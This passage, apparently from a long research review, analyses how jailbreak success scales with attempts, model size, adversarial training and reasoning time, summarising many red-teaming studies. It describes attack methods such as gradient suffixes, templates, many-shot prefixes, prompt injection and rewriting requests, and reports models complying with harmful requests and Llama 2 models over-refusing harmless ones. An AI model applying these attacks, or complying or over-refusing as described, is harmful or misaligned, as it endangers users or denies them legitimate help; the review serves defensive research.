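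The fitted α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, even though there were only two target models. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that adds machine-written suffixes succeeded more often on the first attempt than random text changes did, but the text changes overtook it by the fifteenth. Under one judge, the suffix attack had an α of 0.16 and had succeeded on 75% of requests after 1,000 attempts. By the formula, succeeding on nine-tenths of the remaining requests would take 1.8 million times as many attempts, or nearly two billion per request. For the text changes, with an α of 0.37, the same proportional reduction in unbroken requests would take about 500 times as many attempts. The formula implies that both attacks eventually succeed on every request, but the suffix attack would need too many attempts for this to matter in practice.

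The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. In the others, the fit was borderline or too many requests had success rates near 0 or 1. SABER underestimated more often than it overestimated.

### Power law or exponential

The slow N^(−α) decline requires some requests to have success probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, worked out what happens when there are no such requests. Write the lowest chance of an unsafe answer that any request can approach as 1 − e^(−μ). The unbroken share after k samples is then roughly

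C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk),

where ν describes how rare the safest requests are. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the power law remains. If even the safest request has a 1% chance of an unsafe answer, μ is about 0.01, and by 1,000 samples the exponential factor alone has cut the unbroken share more than 20,000-fold.

Halder and colleagues found that, without an attack, the unbroken share for small open models fell as a power law with repeated sampling. When they added a suffix found by a gradient-based search, the share fell much faster on the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. A stronger GPT model still followed the power law under attack. They conclude that the form of the law depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

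The exponential phase may instead arise because the test contains a limited number of requests. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, points out that a finite list always has a hardest request. Once attacks have almost certainly succeeded on all the others, the share of requests still unbroken depends on that one alone. It falls exponentially, as (1 − θ)^N, where θ is the chance that a single attempt on that request succeeds and N is the number of attempts. Biroli recalculated the curve for random subsets of a 400-request list and found that the exponential phase started later for larger subsets. A model can therefore show an exponential phase on a benchmark even if some requests outside it are harder to break.

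This doesn't fully explain the earlier result. The suffix changed the curve on the same list of requests, so it must have made even the hardest requests easier to break. Biroli's main experiments also used a different attack, which adds random noise to the numbers that represent words inside the model.

Biroli also disputes the fixed exponent. In experiments on two Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. This would happen if the logarithm of θ followed a bell curve, because nearly unbreakable requests would then be rarer than under a Beta distribution. A model based on this idea, fitted to the first 100 attempts, predicted the unbroken share at up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta distribution. A rising exponent would also explain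 why forecasts that use a fixed one, including SABER's, tend to be too low.

The choice of judge had an even larger effect. On the same answers from the smaller Qwen model, the automated judge Granite flagged 4.4% as unsafe, while HarmBench's judge flagged 0.3%. In a blind check, people agreed with 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of HarmBench's. The hardest of the 400 requests had about a 1% chance per attempt of getting an unsafe answer by Granite's labels, but Biroli estimates about 0.005% by HarmBench's. Under stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests never got an unsafe answer in 10,000 attempts. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the chance for each of these at about 0.03% per attempt.

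### Forecasting the most dangerous query

After a developer releases a model, millions of people will send it different queries, most of them only once, and the risk comes mainly from the few most effective ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A developer can often calculate this from the model's word probabilities even if every sampled response is a refusal, so a test with no successes can still provide much more information than a count of failures.

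The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). It then fits a straight line through the ten highest scores in the test, plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, and extends the line to larger numbers of queries. On this line, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks −log p for the best query by the same factor.

For example, suppose the best of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million (10^-6) chance of eliciting a recipe for a poison, and the best of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10^-4) chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the best of 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.2% and the best of 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced no recipe.

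Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested several Claude models. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a bell curve fitted to all the scores were too low 72% of the time, because that method relies on typical queries to predict extreme ones.

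Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but misses every other wording of the same information. In a smaller experiment that sampled full responses, the method correctly predicted whether the best query would succeed on more than half of attempts 75% of the time. The longest forecasts covered three orders of magnitude. For events too rare to sample, researchers can check such estimators only on models small enough that the exact probabilities can be calculated.

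Many queries that are each unlikely to succeed can also be dangerous together. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-50,000 chance of producing a violation, the chance of at least one is 86%. The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that nobody adapts to the model's replies, but neither assumption would hold for a determined attacker.

### Time to first jailbreak

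Medical researchers have long used survival analysis to study the time until an event that some subjects never reach during the study. The method also suits jailbreak tests well. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents, measuring time by the number of attack strategies tried. The hazard at strategy s is the chance that strategy s succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed.

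The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool for censored results, multiplies the survival rates from each step. Suppose testers attack ten requests. The first strategy breaks two and the second breaks one, so the surviving share is 8/10 × 7/8 = 70%. The testers then run out of money for two of the seven survivors. If the third strategy breaks one of the remaining five, the surviving share becomes 70% × 4/5 = 56%, and the estimated success rate is 44%. Counting the two abandoned requests as safe would give 40%, and leaving them out altogether would give 50%.

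In experiments by Talokar and colleagues, a language model wrote attack strategies, each with a harmless-looking persona and a plan that split the harmful task into steps. A second model then talked the target agent through the steps, adapting after each refusal. The researchers allowed up to ten strategies of ten turns each for each of 176 prompts, which covered 44 harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark. Among the prompts that did not name the tools to use, the attack succeeded on 83% with Qwen3-Next, 50% with GPT-5.1 and 26% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the rest, all ten strategies failed, so the experiments show only that success would take more than ten. If the strategies are independent, ten failures on a prompt show with 95% confidence only that each new strategy has less than a 26% chance of success.

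The researchers also add up the cumulative success rates after each strategy from the first to the tenth, so models that break sooner score higher. A model that breaks on 60% of prompts at the first strategy and on no more after that scores 6. A model that breaks on the same 60% only at the tenth strategy scores 0.6, although both have the same final success rate.

Hazards can also be used to compare conditions while accounting for differences in task difficulty. With Qwen3-Next, attacks in Telugu had between 0.44 and 0.74 times the hazard of attacks in English, at 95% confidence. With Gemini 3 Flash, attacks in Urdu had between 1.18 and 2.08 times the hazard of attacks in English. The transcripts suggest that Qwen3-Next used its tools imperfectly in some languages, so it tried to help but did not complete the task. The Telugu result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model refused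 more often, since a low hazard can reflect poor performance on the task as well as strong defenses.

A falling hazard is also easy to misread. In SABER's model, the hazard on the next attempt after N failures is

α / (α + β + N).

With an α of 0.3 and a β of 3, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 9% at the start, 0.3% after 100 failures and 0.03% after 1,000. The target model and each request's own probability stay the same, but the chance falls because the requests that remain are increasingly the hard ones.

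### Requests that never break

A Beta distribution gives no weight to a success probability of exactly zero, so under SABER's basic model every request would eventually succeed with enough attempts. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fixed share of requests never succeeds, for example because a filter always blocks them. The success rate then levels off below 100%.

Finite data may not show whether every request eventually breaks or some never do. In the table, both models start with 30% of requests unbroken after 100 attempts. In model X, every request eventually breaks, and the unbroken share falls in proportion to N^(−0.3), where N is the number of attempts. In model Y, 5% of requests never break, and the other 25% falls in proportion to N^(−0.4).

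| Attempts per request | Unbroken in model X | Unbroken in model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 300 | 21.6% | 21.1% |
| 1,000 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 10,000 | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9% | 5.6% |
| No limit | 0% | 5% |

Between 100 and 1,000 attempts, the curves differ by at most about half a percentage point, less than one request on a list of 159. Even at 10,000 attempts, they differ by only two or three requests. So neither an excellent fit over this range nor an apparent plateau shows whether every request would eventually break. Hughes and colleagues saw apparent plateaus on two models and attributed them to grading errors, because their program had stopped early on answers that people later judged harmless.

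Best-of-N chooses prompts at random, so its success rate can be used to estimate how many of the prompts it can produce would work. A request with 70 letters has 2^70, or about 10^21, versions that differ only in their capitals. If one in a thousand of them worked, an attacker would need 1,000 attempts on average to find one, and there would be about 10^18 working versions.

Even this count depends on what "working" means. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts again at the normal randomness setting, they got harmful answers only about 30% of the time. A prompt with a 30% chance of producing a violation clearly belongs in the violating set, but almost every prompt has some tiny chance of producing one, so the size of the set depends on the minimum chance the tester chooses.

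None of these curves covers prompts that the sampling method would never produce. Hughes and colleagues put 100 sample exchanges, in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On its own, this prefix succeeded on only 6.3% of requests. Combined with random changes, it cut the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274. Random changes to the original request would never have produced the prefix, so a curve fitted to those attempts could not have predicted the drop to 274.

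## Attack cost and model size

An attempt's chance of success depends on the model as well as the attack, so researchers have asked whether larger models are harder to break. A model's size is its number of weights, or parameters, which ranges from under a billion to hundreds of billions or more. Larger models usually follow instructions better, which could help them apply their safety training but could also help them do what an attacker asks. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) sorted published jailbreak results by whether robustness improved, worsened or stayed the same with size, and found some of each.

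### Early results

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid 324 crowdworkers to talk Anthropic's models into harmful answers. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four versions with different safety measures. The workers made 38,961 attempts and rated about 35% of them successful. Most earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, so the pay came to roughly $4 to $5.50 per self-rated success.

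Only the version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became harder to attack as model size increased. In RLHF, a scoring model learns from people's choices between answers, and the language model then learns to earn high scores. But Ganguli and colleagues also measured harm with a scoring model of this kind, so the training had directly targeted the quantity they measured. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

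*HarmBench* (2024) found no correlation between size and robustness within six families of models, which ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness differed a lot between families, which suggests that training matters much more than size.

### Counting the arithmetic

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation an attack needs on models of different sizes. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 2NL arithmetic operations. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore uses about 3.5 trillion operations to write a 250-token answer.

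Each step of the template attack requires generating one such answer and processing it with an 8-billion-parameter judge model. The rewriting attack also uses a 7-billion-parameter helper model. The gradient attack uses no helper, but each step requires 128 runs of the target model to test candidate prompts, plus a gradient calculation that the researchers count as three more runs.

They tested ten models from three families on 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, a similar collection. Each attack had up to ten steps per request and stopped at the first success. For each limit on the number of steps, they plotted the share of requests broken against the average computation spent per request. The compute to 50% risk is the average computation at which this risk–compute curve reaches one half. If an attack never broke half of the requests, they recorded the amount as infinite,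 although the result is censored, meaning that more steps might have broken half.

Three of the models come from the Qwen2.5 family and share a training method, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of size. The table gives their HarmBench results, with computation in trillions of operations.

| Attack | Compute to 50% risk, 0.5B | 3B | 7B | Success within ten steps, 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
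|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| Rewriting | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

The compute needed to reach 50% risk rose about 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest for the gradient attack, and 2.8-fold for templates. The ratios on JailbreakBench were almost the same, at 19.8 and 2.7. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against compute-intensive gradient attacks but does little against low-compute templates.

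### Checking the totals

Some of these totals are lower than the compute that the paper's figures imply for the judge alone. According to the paper, the judge reads about 2,000 tokens per step, which takes an 8-billion-parameter model 32 trillion operations. That is almost four times the 8.2 trillion reported for the whole template attack on the smallest model. Part of the difference arises because the program cut the request and answer to 2,500 characters, or roughly 600 tokens, as described in an appendix.

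The totals seem to include even less than that. On an 8-billion-parameter model with no safety training, templates needed 9.2 trillion operations. Generating the model's answer would have taken at least 2.9 trillion of these, which leaves at most about 6 trillion for the judge.

Comparisons between attacks depend heavily on how much computation is counted for the judge. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gradient attack uses 17 times as much computation as templates, according to the reported totals. If those totals include about 5 trillion operations per step for the judge, counting the full 32 trillion would reduce the ratio to about 5. An attacker who can recognise a useful answer needs no judge, and leaving it out would raise the ratio to about 40.

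The judge also decides which attempts count as successes, and in the rewriting attack it was given the reworded request instead of the original. In one example from the paper, the original request asked for help downloading from a piracy site without getting caught. By the tenth step, the helper had turned this into a request for a guide to sharing open-source software. The target wrote an ordinary guide, and the judge marked it unsafe. By Xu and colleagues' definition, this attack failed because the answer does not fulfil the original request. The 97% success rate for rewriting may therefore be too high.

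### The cost of running a larger target

The largest of the three Qwen models has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each token takes about 15 times as much arithmetic, regardless of safety training. An attack can therefore take much more computation on a larger model even if that model is no better at refusing.

The target model's size affects the gradient attack most, because nearly all of that attack's computation goes into running the target. If the judge takes 5 trillion operations per step, prompts are 100 tokens long and answers are 250 tokens long, a gradient step takes about 18 trillion operations on the smallest model and 190 trillion on the largest, or about 10.5 times as many. A template step takes about 5.3 trillion on the smallest and 8.5 trillion on the largest, only 1.6 times as many, because the judge takes the same number of operations in both cases.

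Dividing the reported ratios by these increases gives about 1.9 times as many steps for the gradient attack and 1.7 times as many for templates. These rough estimates suggest that most of the difference between the 20-fold and 2.8-fold increases comes from the compute needed to run the target.

Success rates within ten steps don't depend on how much compute each step takes. On the largest model, the gradient attack had still failed on 27% of requests after ten steps, and the template attack on 6% after ten attempts. On the smallest model, both figures were 1%. Larger size protected more against the gradient attack than against the template attack, but by much less than would be expected from a 20-fold increase in compute.

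An attacker who runs the model privately has to pay for the extra computation. But ordinary questions also take about 15 times as much computation on the larger model, so the attack is only slightly more expensive relative to normal use.

The attacker can also avoid much of the cost by preparing the attack on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues used the gradient method on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and sent the resulting prompts to Qwen3-8B, which is about 16 times as large. The prompts succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. The success rate rose quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off, so further work on the small model would probably have added little. (One passage in the paper names an 8-billion-parameter model as the source, which would remove the saving, but the results name the small one.)

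### Different training at the same size

Comparing models of the same size removes most of the problem, because a step takes about the same amount of computation on each. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared four versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from successive stages of its training. The base model has learned only to predict text. The next version has also learned from example answers, the third from pairs of better and worse answers, and the last from tasks whose results a program can check.

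| Tulu 3 version | Template compute to 50% risk, trillion operations | Template success within ten steps | Gradient success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.2 | 100% | 100% |
| After example answers | 52.4 | 50% | 31% |
| After answer pairs | 40.9 | 67% | 52% |
| After checkable tasks | 25.7 | 90% | 54% |

Learning from example answers made the template attack take almost six times as much effort, but the two later training stages reversed much of that increase. The researchers suggest that the answer pairs covered few attacks and that rewards for checkable tasks did little to reinforce refusals. Training changed the effort this attack required more than a 15-fold difference in model size did in the Qwen2.5 family.

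Safety training also had mixed effects. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training on attacks written in ordinary language. The rewriting attack succeeded on 75% of requests, down from 98% for the original model, and templates succeeded on 83%, down from 86%. But the gradient attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the gradient attack produces strings unlike anything in the safety training. That could explain why the training didn't help against this attack, but not why it made the model more vulnerable to it.

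The amount of computation an attack needs also depends on what the attacker wants. On the SafeRL model, templates needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% risk for harassment as for cybercrime. On JailbreakBench, the largest difference between categories was about threefold. An average over all requests would overstate the computation needed by someone who only wants help with cybercrime.

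### Success per attempt in recent models

In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) sent the same 400 harmful requests to each of twelve models, first in plain wording and then inside published jailbreak templates. With the templates, the success rate in the Qwen2.5 family fell from 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. In the Llama family, it fell from 65.6% at 1 billion to 53.8% at 3 billion and 17.4% at 70 billion.

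These differences are much larger than those Ehghaghi and colleagues found for templates, partly because their experiment allowed ten attempts per request. If each attempt independently had a 51% chance of success, all ten would fail on fewer than one request in a thousand, so a model with a 71% chance per attempt would have almost the same result.

Pal also compared the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Templates multiplied the odds by about 18 on the smallest Qwen model and by 8 on the largest. Across all twelve models, the increase ranged from 5 to 19 times. Much of the difference between sizes existed without any jailbreak, since plain requests succeeded 11.8% of the time on the smallest Qwen model and 1.8% of the time on the largest.

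However, the test did not isolate the effect of size, because Pal ran the small models locally in compressed form and the large ones on hosted services, with different randomness settings. Two models also broke the pattern: Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had an attack success rate of only 25.4%, while Mixtral, with 47 billion, had 41.0%. Size may help only when a model has had safety training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) found that robustness improved with size in safety-trained Qwen2.5 models but not consistently in models without such training.

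Other recent results are less favourable to large models. *JailBound* (2026) found the highest attack success rates at middle sizes (14 billion parameters for Qwen2.5, 9 billion for Qwen3.5 and 12 billion for Gemma). Pal tested no Qwen2.5 model between 7 and 72 billion parameters and so would have missed a peak at 14 billion. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success across seven models, but a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 12% of the time in a sample that small.

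*SSP-Bench* (2026) found that the share of unsafe answers from the Gemma-3 family rose from 6.2% at 1 billion parameters to 15.6% at 12 billion, then fell to 14.5% at 27 billion. In one example, the 1-billion-parameter model refused to explain how to manipulate a colleague into taking the blame for a mistake, while the 27-billion-parameter model gave detailed instructions after a strong disclaimer.

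### Attacks that work better on larger models

Some attacks depend on abilities that improve with model size. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested prefixes like the one Hughes and colleagues used, in which an assistant complies with a series of harmful requests. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, while 256 worked consistently. The attack uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

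If P is the probability of a particular harmful answer after n examples, the average of −log P followed the law

−log P = Cn^(−α) + K,

where C, α and K are constants fitted to the data. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a larger α and needed fewer examples to reach the same probability of a harmful answer. If K is zero, halving −log P takes 2^(1/α) times as many examples. That is 16 times as many when α is 0.25, but only 4 times as many when α is 0.5.

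Which model is harder to break can depend on whether effort is measured in examples or computation. If one model is ten times as large as another and needs half as many examples, it takes about five times as much computation to attack. Someone who writes the examples by hand would still find the larger model easier to break.

Larger models can also be more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model processes. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that sort search results by relevance. Larger Gemma-3 models were mostly easier to hijack. The Qwen3 results were less consistent, and one attack succeeded 99.9% of the time on the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

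### The gap between attacker and target

A target's robustness also depends on how capable the attacker is. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues had language models attack one another in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025). They fine-tuned 22 open models, mostly on about 1,500 harmful examples, to remove their refusals. These attackers and 29 targets formed more than 600 pairs. Each attacker used four methods, with up to 25 attempts per method on each of 50 HarmBench requests. The researchers scored each pair by the success rate of its best method.

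They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, both between 0 and 1, the capability gap is

gap = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(t / (1 − t)).

For each target, they fitted a straight line relating this gap to the logarithm of the odds of success. The median line across targets was

log odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

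More capable targets are harder for a given attacker to break. If a target scores 60%, an attacker that scores 40% would succeed on about 10% of requests, one that also scores 60% on about 31%, and one that scores 80% on about 71%. The set of inputs that make a model break its rules stays the same after release, but attackers can find more of them in practice as better attackers become available.

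This may help explain why the rewriting attack by Ehghaghi and colleagues worked about equally well at every size. Its helper was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, and no target within that family was more capable than the helper. But the capability gap cannot fully explain the result. With the exam scores that Panfilov and colleagues report, the median line predicts that success would fall from about 85% on the smallest model to 31% on the largest. The judge's leniency towards reworded requests may account for some of the difference between the predicted and observed results.

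Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that safety training is the reason, since the Llama 2 models tended to refuse even harmless requests and one Llama 3 model seems to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

The researchers also used the median line to forecast the success rate of human red-teamers, assuming a human scores 89.8% on the exam. They predicted 31% against a target with the same score and about 11% against one that scores 95%. But the four methods don't cover everything people try, and a person who finds a trick on one request can reuse it on the next. An exam score is also a poor guide to how well a model trained specifically to attack others will do.

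A new model isn't always harder to break than the one before it. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, using two of the four methods from the capability study. The attacks succeeded on 5.76% of requests to Opus 4.8, 2.72% of requests to Fable 5, and 8.19% of requests to Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 is at least as capable as Fable 5, the capability gap alone would not predict this increase.

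## Attack cost and investment in defence

A developer can use computation to defend a model before release, by training it on attacks, or afterwards, by letting it reason for longer before each answer. Researchers have measured how much more effort an attacker then needs. It is harder to tell whether these defences also stop attacks that the developer did not find in its own search.

### Adversarial training

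In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the current model, adds the successful attacks and the correct responses to the training data, trains the model on them, and attacks the new version. Each round needs new attacks because the model soon resists the old ones and has little more to learn from them.

Ordinary training looks for the model f with the lowest average error on examples x with correct answers y. Adversarial training looks for the model with the lowest average worst-case error:

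minimise over f: average over x of [ max over t in T of error(f(t(x)), y) ].

T is the set of changes t that an attacker can make to an input. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that the developer has to choose T in advance, even though nobody can list all the ways to disguise a harmful request. The maximum over T is also only an estimate, because the developer can train only on the worst inputs its own attack program finds.

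Howe and colleagues measured how spending affects this loop in a paper first released in 2024 and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They turned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, into classifiers that choose between two labels, such as "spam" and "not spam". An attack adds a short string to an email that the classifier labels correctly, and succeeds if the label changes. The simplest attack tries ten random tokens at a time. GCG, a gradient-based attack, improves ten tokens step by step. BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions as it goes.

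In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked 200 examples, added the results to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. With GCG, they increased the attack from 8 steps to 64 during training, because an attack of fixed strength soon failed almost every time. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall because each round required more.

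### When both sides spend more

Attackers also got steady returns on computation. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the computation spent on each input, the results roughly followed

log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a × log κ + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. While ρ is small, it grows in proportion to κ^a, so with an a of 0.5 an attacker would need four times as much computation to double the success rate.

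A small amount of adversarial training made the Pythia spam classifiers much harder to attack. Before this training, an attack that used a millionth of the model's pretraining computation on each email succeeded about half the time. The success rate fell below 10% after the defender used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation on adversarial training, as much as the attacker would use on ten emails.

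Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate as the defender puts more computation into adversarial training. When they plotted the attacker's computation against the defender's on logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who uses four times as much computation only doubles the amount the attacker needs. So if both sides double their computation, the attack success rate rises. The slope was even less favourable to the defender when the attacker used a method or position that the training had not covered.

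The slope compares how fast attack and defence compute grow, not how much each side uses. The defender spends compute on training once, while the attacker spends it again on each email, unless one attack string works on many emails. The balance shifted towards the defender as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it.

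### How the defence bill grows with model size

Canale used the public data from these experiments to estimate how much defence a larger model needs, and registered the method and the decision rule before examining any results. The main analysis covers eight Pythia spam classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, each trained twice. Canale added up the computation spent on adversarial training, including the search for attacks, up to the point where a 128-step GCG attack succeeded on no more than 10% of emails.

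The computation needed for defence grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of model parameters (95% confidence interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large needed about four times as much. Pretraining computation grows in proportion to N because all the Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so defence computation fell from about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Over that range, defence computation rose about 33-fold, while the computation needed to run the 128-step attack rose about 340-fold. The exponents for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49, although one of them was too uncertain to classify.

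The exponent may be too low because the training method changed with model size. The smallest model went through 60 rounds of training and the largest through 5, and the attacks used in training strengthened more slowly for small models, which probably inflated the amount of training needed to defend them. The four smallest models shared one method, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the change in method lowered the overall exponent.

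The choice of training attack mattered more than the amount of computation. When the classifiers were trained only against random tokens, no classifier of any size reached the 10% target against GCG, and the lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%. In this case the defender's computation is censored, because either the target takes more of this training than anyone tried or this training can never reach it.

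All these results come from small classifiers, not assistants. A spam filter chooses between two answers, while an assistant writes free text. In most of these tests the attacker controlled only ten tokens at the end of a fixed prompt, whereas an assistant may have to handle long conversations, images and web pages from an attacker. Howe and colleagues point out that content filters are also classifiers, so the results may apply more directly to safeguard classifiers. Canale does not claim that the exponent holds for assistants.

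Adversarial training of an assistant also needs an extra step to produce correct responses, because there is no single correct label to learn. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google did this for its Gemini 2.5 models. Its researchers generated thousands of hidden instructions to trick the model into actions such as emailing a user's passport number to an attacker. For each one that worked, they added a warning to the prompt and let the model try again. They then trained the model on the responses that completed the user's task and ignored the hidden instruction.

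### Reasoning time as a defence

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can let them reason for longer. Zaremba and colleagues tested this as a defence on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training for the tasks. In one test, the prompt contained an arithmetic problem and a block of text that the model was told to ignore. The attacker filled the block with examples and arguments for giving the answer 42. The attack succeeded more often with more text, but for any fixed amount of text its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Instructions planted in web pages gave a similar result.

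The researchers also asked 40 human red-teamers to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The red-teamers searched until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tested each level with the 80 prompts that had worked at the other four.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
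| Share of prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Human effort per successful attack doubled from the lowest reasoning level to the highest. But with only 20 successes per level, each average has a standard error of roughly a fifth of its value, if attempts are independent. The three middle levels are therefore indistinguishable, and the difference between the lowest and highest is only about two standard errors. Even at the highest level, a successful attack took only about 23 attempts on average.

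Longer reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule, but it did not help when the rule was ambiguous. An automated attacker given a set of harmful requests broke the models within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It usually removed the obvious bad intent first, for example by turning a question about hiding suicide plans from helplines into one about online privacy tools. Zaremba and colleagues attribute these successes to a mismatch between the judge and the models' rules, since a general answer about privacy may not break those rules.

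Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. A "think less" prompt made o1-mini reason much less, which made it easier to break, though the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. At every level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in the typical case, apparently because the model had become stuck in unproductive loops. A developer can monitor for unusually short or long reasoning, but asking for more reasoning does not guarantee that the model uses it well.

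Later tests on open models narrowed the claim further. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, varied the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens on 12 models. QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of injected instructions at the longest limit, up from 35% at the shortest. Longer reasoning made little difference on plainly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every limit.

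Longer reasoning can be harmful if the attacker can read it. Wu and colleagues treat each reasoning token as another chance to reveal something forbidden. If each token has at least a probability p of doing so, the chance that a chain of L tokens reveals something is at least 1 − (1 − p)^L, the same formula as for repeated attempts. With a p of one in 10,000, that minimum is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When the researchers judged the reasoning instead of the final answer, one 14-billion-parameter model resisted about 90% of prompt injections at first, but below 20% as the limit on reasoning tokens increased.

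Altered images still fooled a version of o1 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning in the original tests, as *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) notes. The paper argues that reasoning helps only if the model can still interpret the attacked input well enough to follow its instructions. To test this, the researchers told three image-reading models to ignore the text in a picture while a gradient-based attack altered the pixels. The instruction made the attack much harder on the model with the most adversarial training and made almost no difference on the one with less. On the model with none, the attack succeeded despite the instruction. A larger reasoning model also gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers had adversarially trained the part that processes images. Reasoning time therefore seems to add to the benefit of adversarial training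 more than it replaces it. Unlike training, it is also something the developer has to pay for on every answer.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

Both Howe's and Canale's results suggest that adversarial training works only as well as the attacks used in it, which is a reason to invest in a better attacker. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 15, 2026) describes an attacker model that the company trained with as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs. GPT-Red and a group of defender models trained together through self-play. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a failure, such as a successful prompt injection, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

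OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios that were not part of its training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, while the humans found one in 13%. So in at least 71% of the scenarios, a working attack existed that the humans did not find. OpenAI does not report how much effort each side spent, so the comparison does not show which needed less.

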